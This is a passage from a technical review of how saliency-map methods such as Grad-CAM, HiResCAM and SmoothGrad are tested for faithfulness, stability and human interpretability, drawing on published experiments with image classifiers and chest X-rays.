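Reversing a perfectly faithful map would put the pixels in exactly the wrong order, with the most important ones given the lowest values. The reversed map would still pass the test whenever the faithful one did, because reversing the maps of both the trained and the reset network leaves the rank correlation between them unchanged.

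## Do the highlighted regions drive the prediction?

A saliency map can depend on the model and still highlight regions that don't drive the prediction. Some of these errors follow from how SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM calculate their maps. Researchers can detect others only by hiding or deleting part of an image.

### What Grad-CAM loses by averaging

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. This loses information whenever the gradients vary from one position to another. Take the two feature maps from the earlier example again, now with a gradient for every position:

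A_1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], with gradients [[−1, 1], [1, 1]]

A_2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with gradients [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

The average gradients are still 0.5 and 1, so the Grad-CAM map is still [[2, 0], [0, 2]], with two equally bright corners. But the first filter responds only in the top left corner, where its gradient is −1. If the rest of the network is linear, that corner lowers the class score by 4, while the bottom right corner raises it by 2. The map therefore shows the top left corner as evidence for the class when it is evidence against it.

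Grad-CAM can just as easily omit a region that raises the score. If the gradients for the first feature map are [[3, −1], [−1, −1]], they average to 0, so the feature map gets a weight of 0 and a corner that raises the score by 12 disappears from the saliency map.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a simple repair. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, and only then adds up the feature maps:

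H_c = ReLU(Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A_k) ⊙ A_k)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. In the first example, the sum is [[−4, 0], [0, 2]], and the ReLU leaves only the 2 in the bottom right corner.

In a network that ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer gives exactly the amount that each position adds to the class score, before the ReLU is applied to the map. This is because the score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. If the network also averages each feature map before the fully connected layer, as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet do, the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map and HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM. Neither method is guaranteed to give these amounts for VGG-16, which ends in three fully connected layers.

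To measure how much Grad-CAM maps differ from the true contributions, Draelos and Carin had to remove the average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. They then compared the two on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. On the ResNet variant, the average distance between them ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was 0 by construction, so the experiment tests only Grad-CAM.

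Grad-CAM, the less faithful method, was slightly better at finding objects. On the ResNet variant, its maps overlapped hand-drawn outlines by 31.8% on average, and HiResCAM maps by 29.1%. Mechanical Turk workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made which. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM one in 14%. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an outline should never be used to measure correctness, and their results support this, because ranking the methods by overlap would have favored the less faithful one.

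They also show chest CT scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps marked the lungs, but the Grad-CAM maps marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network for a fault it didn't have.

### Highlights where the network cannot look

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom of an image. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16 and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to the rest of the network. The values in the upper five rows still depend on large windows of pixels, so only the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

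The network was trained on ImageNet, and its first guess was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a version without the block. The researchers then made 100 composite images, each with one animal above the line and another of the same class in the hidden strip, and used an image generator to make 100 similar ones. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of the squared values in the strip and divided it by the same measure for the whole map.

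| Method | Composite photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Any value above zero is an error, because nothing in the strip can change the prediction. However, the percentages exaggerate how much of the highlight fell in the strip. A score of 22.7% means that the strip held about 5% of the sum of squares, and a completely uniform map would score 49%. Grad-CAM put most of its highlight in the visible part, but a reader who saw the highlight in the strip might well conclude that the network had used the second animal.

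Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Its weights are random, except for those that connect the lower half, which are zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the disconnected half. This is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network. With random weights, the sum before Grad-CAM's final ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average must be positive.

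HiResCAM avoids the error because the gradients in the disconnected rows are zero, but its maps are blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% is hidden. The pixels in between can still affect the prediction through the windows of the upper rows. A blank area on a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the pixels underneath, and the guarantee covers only positions in the feature maps.

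Neither experiment counts against Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet. Average pooling treats all positions alike, so nobody could build such a wall just behind that layer. The gradients are also the same at every position, so averaging them loses nothing. These reasons don't apply to VGG-16 or to earlier layers, and HiResCAM is an alternative that takes no more computation.

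### Adding the same amount to every class score

Softmax uses only the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function g of the image:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

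Adding the same function g to every class score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to each score's gradient. Suppose a network scores "cat" as 3a + b and "dog" as 0, where a and b are pixel values. The gradient map for "cat" is (3, 1). Adding 100b to both scores makes them 3a + 101b and 100b. Their difference is still 3a + b, so the network gives the same probabilities for every image. But the map for "cat" is now (3, 101), which makes b seem to be almost the only pixel that matters. SmoothGrad gives the same two maps because both networks are linear.

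In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) moved Grad-CAM maps without changing any of the model's probabilities. They used VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16, and added ten times the sum of the activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer to every class score. In their pictures, the map for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top left corner, and the maps for "maze" and for a dog moved there too. Maps computed from the probabilities instead of the scores did not move.

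The pictures are puzzling, because Grad-CAM's averaging should spread the change out. Under the standard formula, the addition raises every filter's weight by the same amount, which would brighten any area with strong activations rather than the corner in particular. The software that made the pictures may have skipped the averaging. Either way, the map should change even though the network behaves the same.

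Networks in everyday use are probably much less exposed to this problem. If the last layer is linear, the updates that plain gradient descent makes to the class weights add up to zero, so the average of those weights stays where it started, usually close to zero. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. A large shared term would therefore normally appear only if someone altered the network. But Lerma and Lucas warn that such an alteration would be hard to notice in a downloaded model, and that further training would not remove it.

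Computing the map from the probability solves the problem but makes the gradient very small when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability P is P(1 − P) times the gradient of the difference between the scores. For a network that is 99.99% sure, this factor is about 0.0001, and small irregularities can outweigh the signal. The noisy copies on which the network was least sure would also dominate SmoothGrad's average. Experiments haven't settled whether scores or probabilities are better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of the Grad-CAM type tended to do better with probabilities, while neither option was consistently better for gradient methods.

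Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why gradient maps look sensible when they could in principle look like anything. They suggest that the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. The gradient would then point towards a more typical cat and need not show what separates cats from dogs. To test this, they trained variants of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with an extra training goal that either improved or worsened this rough model. Gradients from the improved variant identified the pixels that were unimportant to an ordinary ResNet better than that ResNet's own gradients did.

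A map taken from another network can't show what this one computed, so this result weakens the case for trusting gradients that look good or score well. The advice to avoid score gradients altogether seems too strong, since the other network's gradients may simply have been less noisy.

### Features that matter only in other images

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested gradient maps on BlockMNIST, a dataset of images made of blocks, where the position of the digit that determines the label varies between blocks. When the top block of an image contained nothing informative, the gradient map of a normally trained network still highlighted it, because other images had their digit there. The paper calls this feature leakage and proves that it occurs in a simplified version of the task for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer.

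A linear model leaks in the same way, since its gradient map is identical for every image. If the model has learned to detect digits in both blocks, the map highlights both, whichever one contains the digit. The map correctly measures sensitivity, because drawing a digit in the empty block would change the score, but a reader who takes it as the reason for this particular answer will be wrong about half of it. In a medical scan, the equivalent would be a highlight on healthy tissue where tumours often appear in other patients.

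Averaging over noisy copies of the same image doesn't remove the network's sensitivity to the empty block, so SmoothGrad presumably leaks as well. Grad-CAM is partly protected because it multiplies its weights by activations, so a filter that doesn't activate in the empty block adds nothing to the map there.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model will respond to a change. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

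- **Completeness:** the values for all features add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem doesn't cover gradient maps or SmoothGrad, because they are not complete, or Grad-CAM, because it scores positions in feature maps and discards negative values.

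Two models with one feature each show how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model outputs x. The second rises as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the feature a value of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second. A user can't predict the direction of the change from the value of 1, but can from the gradients at the input, which are 1 and −1.

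Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart, as long as the family of models is flexible enough to bend at points away from the input, as ReLU networks are. This is a worst-case result, so a complete method can still work well on the networks that people actually train. But the problem also occurs in simple models. For a random family of one-feature models, they prove that a complete and linear method gives a value with the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

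They also prove that the gradient always correctly shows whether an output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. For SmoothGrad, they have only experimental results. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether each of five methods could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could beat SHAP and Integrated Gradients on simple tables of data, but all five did about as well as random guessing on images.

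The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it sounds, because it concerns single pixels. The researchers sampled 10 pixels per image, and smaller changes sometimes left the computed output unchanged. People use saliency maps to see which regions matter, and the experiment didn't test regions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a newer theorem, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, whatever method produces it. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features. The result should matter for images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, although the paper works out its effects for decision trees and linear models.

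Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer and then querying the model many times. For a saliency map, the obvious query is to remove the highlighted region and see how the prediction changes.

### Deletion tests and unnatural images

A deletion test ranks an image's pixels by their saliency map values, replaces the top 10% with black or grey, then the top 20%, and so on, and records the network's output at each step. The faster the output falls, the better the map's score. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the top pixels first.

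The effect of deleting a region also depends on whether we measure the score or the probability. In the earlier husky example, fur counts double for both breeds and ears count only for "husky". If fur and ears are both 1, the scores are 3 for "husky" and 2 for "shih-tzu", and the probability of "husky" is 73%. Deleting the fur lowers both scores by 2, so the probability stays at 73%. Deleting the ears lowers the husky score by only 1, but the shih-tzu score doesn't change, so the probability drops to 50%. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording probabilities or accuracy.

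The larger difficulty is that the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

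### Deleting and retraining

The test that Hooker and colleagues built on this result is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset and average their test accuracy.
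4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting random pixels.

The tests used ImageNet and datasets of birds and food. Deleting the pixels that gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than deleting random pixels. Plain SmoothGrad also did worse than random, and worse than a single gradient map, while requiring 15 times as much computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on all three datasets.

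Some of this contrast may come from how the signs of the values affected the ranking of pixels. Hooker and colleagues also squared single maps without averaging, which lifted all three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring preserves the order of absolute values, so the plain maps were probably ranked by signed values, which puts pixels with large negative gradients last. People who display absolute values, as Smilkov and colleagues did for ImageNet, are using a different ranking from the one that failed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* likewise reports that gradient methods consistently depended on absolute values. But squaring alone helped only a little, so signs don't explain most of SmoothGrad-Squared's advantage.

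The shape of the deleted area may explain more. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. A network can partly reconstruct a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object, such as a bird. Scattered holes that follow the bird's outline may also reveal its shape to the new network, which would help explain how a method can do worse than chance.

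Grad-CAM's results fit this explanation. Hooker and colleagues didn't test it, but two later papers ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among three methods that clearly beat the rest. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), it was among the best four, and the researchers suspected that its smooth maps gave it a small advantage. Their own method had been slightly behind, but caught up when they blurred its maps. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test. Grad-CAM's good scores are therefore some evidence that it finds informative regions, but poor evidence that it does so better than a method with sharper maps.

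ROAR also tests a map on a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. If a dog's ears and tail are each enough to identify it, the original network may use only the ears. A correct map highlights the ears, but after they are deleted, the new network learns to use the tail and accuracy hardly drops. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can make a good map score badly at first, but they argue that accuracy should fall sharply once enough pixels are deleted. They add that a large early drop is strong evidence that the deleted pixels mattered. Their result for plain SmoothGrad is thus a good reason not to assume that it finds the most informative pixels, but it doesn't prove that the original network ignored the pixels SmoothGrad highlighted.

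### Tests that name the alternative

More recent deletion tests have become more specific. Elisha and colleagues (2026) propose four, including one for maps that explain why a network chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". This test deletes the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and tracks the probability of "shih-tzu" minus the probability of "husky". A good map makes this difference rise quickly. In the example above, deleting the ears raises it from −0.46 to 0, while deleting the fur leaves it unchanged. Because the test uses probabilities, adding the same function to every class score can't change the result for a given map.

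This test doesn't retrain the network, so the problem of unnatural images remains. Elisha and colleagues used black pixels and also tried blur, random noise and other replacements, and the trends across methods stayed the same. This makes it less likely that their ranking of methods depends on one kind of replacement, but all the replacements could still share an error, since images like a husky with blurred ears are also rare in the training data. A high deletion score is also only weakly linked to how useful a map is to people.

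## How much the map changes with settings, training runs and method

Two people can follow the published advice for SmoothGrad, explain the same prediction, and get different maps because one added 10% noise and the other 20%. A reader usually sees only one of these maps and can't tell how the other would have looked. The meaning of a difference between maps depends on its cause. Averaging more noisy samples reduces differences due to sampling error. Two noise levels, or two methods, may measure different things, so both maps can be right. If someone retrained the network before making the second map, the maps may differ because the network itself changed.

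### Noise level and sample count

Changing the noise level can reverse SmoothGrad's ranking of two pixels. Suppose the score is S = min(*a*, 1) + 0.2*b*, where *a* and *b* are pixel values and *a* = 1.2. SmoothGrad gives pixel *b* a value of 0.2 at any noise level. The value for pixel *a* is 0.16 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.31 if the standard deviation is 0.4. Pixel *b* therefore looks more important at the lower noise level, and pixel *a* at the higher one. Each map correctly shows the gradient of the score blurred at its own noise level.

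In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used 1,735 ImageNet photographs to measure how SmoothGrad maps change with the number of noisy copies and the noise level. They compared maps averaged over 50 noisy copies with maps averaged over 100 to 800. The maps looked stable, but their pixel values changed. In one example, the difference between the 50-copy and 800-copy maps was over five times as large for an ordinary ResNet-50 as for one trained to resist adversarial images. The maps were also highly sensitive to the noise level. Accuracy scores averaged over the whole dataset did not reveal this sensitivity, so a good benchmark score doesn't mean that an individual map is stable.

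Averaging over more copies also made the maps of two different networks look more alike, raising the SSIM between the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map and the resistant network's gradient map by a factor of up to about 1.4. Bansal and colleagues warn that removing noise may hide real differences between networks. But noise lowers the SSIM between any two maps, so the averaging may instead have uncovered a similarity that was already there. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

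The recommended noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range for images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that this happens to about 12.6% of pixels across 1,000 ImageNet images at the 20% noise level, and attributes some of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values. The problem is worst in very dark and very bright areas. A black pixel leaves the valid range in half of the noisy copies, compared with about 1% for a mid-grey pixel.

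### Layer, colour scale and threshold

Grad-CAM has no noise setting, but the user has to choose a layer. For a ResNet, there is a mathematical reason to prefer the last convolutional layer. For most transformers there is no such reason, so if the highlight moves when the layer changes, users should not rely on its position.

Display settings can change how a saliency map looks even when its values stay the same. If four regions have the values 10, 4, 4 and 1, and the software hides everything below half the maximum, only the first region remains visible. If the software first caps high values at 6, the cut-off falls to 3 and three regions remain. A colour scale that changes abruptly from green to yellow can also create an apparent border where the values change gradually.

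*Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) rescales SmoothGrad values to between 0 and 1, then applies a threshold to turn them into a black-and-white mask. It also prints the unmasked maps, so readers can see what the threshold removed.

*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a tuberculosis study, compares Grad-CAM with XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients and scores whole regions. The two methods usually highlighted similar parts of a chest X-ray but sometimes differed in extent and severity. The XRAI overlays showed only regions at or above the 70th percentile, so this display cutoff may explain some of the difference. A percentile cutoff also highlights about the same share of every image, even when the evidence is weak.

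### A constant that changes the map but not the prediction

Software can store the same picture with pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, asked whether this choice affects saliency maps. They added a constant m to every input and used a second network with the same weights, but with each first-layer bias b changed to b − wᵀm, where w is the unit's weights. The bias change cancels the input shift, so both networks give the same predictions.

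In the two-pixel model S = 3a + b, the score is 1.5 when a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. Subtracting 1 from both pixels gives −0.8 and −0.1, and adding 4 to the score restores it to 1.5. The gradient map is (3, 1) in both cases, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0.6, 0.9) before the shift and (−2.4, −0.1) after it.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and 98.3% accuracy. Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation passed because their maps were identical for both versions. Gradient times input failed. Integrated Gradients failed with a zero baseline but passed with a black-image baseline, because the value of black shifted with the other pixel values. When the constant varied from pixel to pixel, the black baseline failed too.

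SmoothGrad behaves like the method it averages. In Kindermans and colleagues' input-shift test, it passed with plain gradients and with Guided Backpropagation, but failed with gradient times input. They did not test Grad-CAM, but it should pass too, since the shift leaves the outputs of the first layer and every later layer unchanged.

"Unreliable" is too harsh a word for some of these failures. Gradient times input measures each pixel's contribution relative to zero, which means black in one version of the digits and white in the other. Someone who knows how the software stores pixels can interpret both maps, but few readers know this, which is a good reason not to multiply a SmoothGrad map by the image.

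People can also deliberately alter images or models so that the map misleads while the prediction stands, as Galinkin points out.

### Chest X-rays and retrained networks

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran four tests on eight saliency methods, using two public sets of chest X-rays. One set has 10,675 images, with outlines drawn around any pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Its test set held 1,068 images, of which 246 showed pneumothorax. The other has 14,863 images, with boxes drawn around any pneumonia. Its test set held 1,486 images, of which 601 showed pneumonia.

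The researchers further trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on the X-rays. The networks classified well. Given one X-ray with the condition and one without, they scored the first higher 89% to 94% of the time.

The main measure of localization was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The area combines both across all highlighting thresholds, and a perfect map scores 1. The low standard for comparison was a single picture, the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, used for every patient. The high standard was a set of networks trained to find the abnormality directly.

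The average picture, which is the same for every patient, scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia, while the specially trained networks scored 0.404 and 0.596. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average picture, and SmoothGrad was significantly worse than it. For pneumonia, Grad-CAM was the second-best of the eight methods, but both Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored below the average picture. SmoothGrad maps from an untrained network matched the pneumonia boxes better than SmoothGrad maps from the trained one.

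A second measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random pixel inside the outline has a higher value than a random pixel outside it. Grad-CAM scored 0.651 for pneumothorax and 0.809 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad, apparently listed under the abbreviation "SD", scored 0.699 and 0.624. The average picture scored higher than both, at 0.730 and 0.886.

The maps may have been faithful despite these results. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax but may lie mostly outside the outline, so a faithful map of a network that used the tube would score badly. Their advice to train a detection or segmentation network when location is the goal applies whether or not the maps were faithful.

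The researchers randomized Inception v3's weights from the top layer down. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps from before and after randomization fell below the average SSIM for 50 random pairs of maps of different X-rays.

The repeatability test compared the maps of two separately trained Inception v3 networks, and the reproducibility test compared those of Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. The pass mark for both tests was an SSIM of 0.5.

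| SSIM between maps | SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | SmoothGrad, pneumonia | Grad-CAM, pneumothorax | Grad-CAM, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and fully reset network | 0.565 | 0.253 | 0.430 | 0.369 |
| Different X-rays, same network | 0.314 | 0.315 | 0.435 | 0.542 |
| Two trained copies of Inception v3 | 0.176 | 0.270 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 | below 0.5 | 0.184 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |

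Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on both datasets, though by only 0.005 on pneumothorax. SmoothGrad failed on pneumothorax and passed on pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation, which failed in 2018, passed on both, although its SSIM dropped below the threshold only once the researchers had reset the bottom layer. Results this close to a threshold, or this dependent on the dataset, are weak evidence for or against a method.

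SmoothGrad was the least repeatable of the eight methods after retraining, on both datasets. Its maps of the same X-ray from two trained copies of a network were less alike than its maps of different X-rays from a single copy. Grad-CAM's pass on pneumonia is weaker evidence of repeatability than it seems, because even its maps of different patients had an average SSIM of 0.542, which is above the pass mark.

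The two copies of Inception v3 were about equally accurate, but they may have learned to use different evidence. If so, faithful maps should differ, and Arun and colleagues accept that two models need not have the same explanation. Their study can't show how much of the variation in the maps came from the networks and how much from the methods. A doctor shouldn't treat a highlight from one trained copy as a fact about the disease.

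*Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, 2023) treats the random starting weights as a source of uncertainty that averaging over many networks can remove, though this takes considerably more computation. Averaging makes sense for a scientist who wants to know which features of the data go with an outcome. It is less useful for checking a hospital's network, because the average may not describe any single network.

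### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one said the methods often disagreed. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that raw values from different methods could not be compared.

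The researchers then compared six methods, including SmoothGrad but not Grad-CAM. With a ResNet-18 and 1,449 photographs, the rank correlation between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients over all pixels was 0.001, or practically no relation. Other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. LIME and KernelSHAP, two closely related methods that score patches instead of pixels, had a correlation of 0.898.

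Some disagreement is legitimate because methods can measure different things. In the two-pixel example, it is correct to rank a first by sensitivity and b first by contribution. Krishna and colleagues found the same split in tabular data, where SmoothGrad agreed with plain gradients, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input. This can't explain all the disagreement on photographs, because methods that measure similar things also disagreed there. A rank correlation over all pixels also depends on the order of thousands of unimportant ones, so two maps could highlight the same dog and still have a correlation close to zero.

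To see how people settle such conflicts, the researchers showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for a network that predicted scores from COMPAS, a tool for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. The data had only seven features and no images. Participants who preferred one explanation mostly gave one of these reasons:

- **The method is better in general (33%)**, for instance because of its theory or because it is newer.
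- **The explanation matches intuition (32%).**
- **LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).**

Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and gradient times input in 7.0%. When SmoothGrad disagreed with the plain gradient, they chose SmoothGrad or neither.

Fourteen participants said they had met disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were. The figure of 86% who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people. Still, choosing the map that matches intuition favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

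A better rule is to decide first whether the question is about sensitivity or contribution, which often rules out one of the maps. If two maps of the same quantity still differ, the user can change the disputed region and see how the output changes. Maps can also agree and still be wrong, because two methods can share an error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that their explanations agree more, but this removes disagreement as a warning sign without necessarily making either explanation more faithful.

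### Training networks for steadier maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also change the network instead of the saliency method. They start from a model with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function. If M is the gradient map, moving the input from x to x′ changes it by a limited amount:

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

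The map is therefore steady if the weights are small and the slope of H changes slowly. The bound doesn't cover a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, so for most image networks it is only a motivation and doesn't guarantee a steady map.

The training method combines adversarial training with a smoothing block near the start of the network. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each image that increases the network's error most, then trains the network on the changed image. The smoothing block blurs each feature map, combines the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals.

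The researchers tested the method on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Adversarial training concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when noise was added to the image. The smoothing block made the maps even more stable. But they scored worse (higher) on relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores.

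| Training | Accuracy: Fashion MNIST | Accuracy: CIFAR-10 | Accuracy: ImageNette | Output stability: Fashion MNIST | Output stability: CIFAR-10 | Output stability: ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 96.3% | 11.03 | 2.33 | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 70.8% | 13.12 | 2.55 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 80.8% | 66.6% | 11.77 | 2.54 | 2.77 |

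Smoothing with a Gaussian blur partly reversed the decline, but on all three datasets the gradient maps were still slightly worse on this measure than under ordinary training. With a median filter instead, the maps were better than under ordinary training on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette, but not on CIFAR-10.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. The full method lost about 10 percentage points on the two simpler datasets and nearly 30 on ImageNette. Accuracy on adversarial images improved, rising from 4.8% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10 but only from 1.6% to 13.5% on ImageNette. People also rated the steadier maps higher, but few hospitals would accept such a large loss of accuracy to get them.

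Bhusal and colleagues tested only gradient maps and Integrated Gradients. Bansal and colleagues provide some evidence on SmoothGrad, whose maps barely changed with the number of samples in their adversarially trained networks. Those networks also lost accuracy, with the ResNet-50 falling from 75.59% to 56.25% on ImageNet.

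## How people read the maps and whether they believe too much

A stable and faithful map can still mislead someone who misreads it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, divide reading a map into three steps. A person first looks at the image and the highlight, then judges whether the highlight fits an object. These two steps are perceptual. In the third, the person forms a belief about the model.

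### Does the highlight fit the object?

Zhao and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and showed them to 90 people, most of them without a known background in AI. Thirty people saw heatmaps, thirty saw contour lines, and thirty saw masks, which show only the parts of an image where the map's values exceed a threshold. In each of 60 trials, a participant looked at nine versions of the same map, drawn with different thresholds or colour ranges, and selected every version that captured an outlined object.

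The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly. Overestimating maps covered at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of the highlighted area lay on it. Underestimating maps covered at most 25% of the object, with at least 75% of the highlighted area inside it. People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions for overestimating maps and 2.41 for underestimating maps.

A common automatic score, intersection over union (IoU), treats oversized and undersized highlights alike. It divides the area that the highlight and the object share by the total area they cover. A highlight that covers a whole dog and is four times the dog's size has an IoU of 0.25. So does a highlight that lies inside the dog and covers a quarter of it. People were clearly more lenient about oversized highlights than undersized ones.

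This leniency matters for Grad-CAM because its grid is so coarse that a highlight on a small object almost inevitably extends past the object's edges. A reader who excuses the extra area may also fail to notice when a network relies on the surroundings. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the highlight fits a beagle well enough that a reader could conclude the network predicted "beagle", although it might have predicted "grass".

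The type of display also affected how many versions of a map people accepted. An increase of 0.1 in IoU added about 0.8 accepted versions for heatmaps, but only 0.4 for masks. People apparently used the colours to discount faint areas, which they couldn't do with a mask. On one map of a polar bear, a dim area separated two bright ones. A participant who saw heatmaps accepted six versions of it, while one who saw masks accepted three. Contour lines did about as well as heatmaps but took more mental effort. People also accepted maps with a few concentrated bright areas more readily than maps with a complicated spread of values, especially when the map overestimated the object.

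None of these answers was right or wrong, because the researchers asked whether the highlight fitted the object, not what the network had predicted. The results therefore describe what makes a map plausible. Zhao and colleagues also built a tool that predicts, for each display setting, whether viewers will say that a map fits. Designers could use it to avoid confusing displays, but they could also use it to make an unfaithful map more convincing without changing any of its values.

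### Matching maps to classes

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people a photograph of an animal with four maps, one for each of a VGG-16 network's four highest-scoring classes. They asked which map belonged to the true class. The participants knew some machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, the best result of nine methods, and 31.7% with plain gradient maps. SmoothGrad scored between plain gradient maps and FullGrad, another gradient method, which scored 23.7%, so it was at best slightly better than guessing for this purpose.

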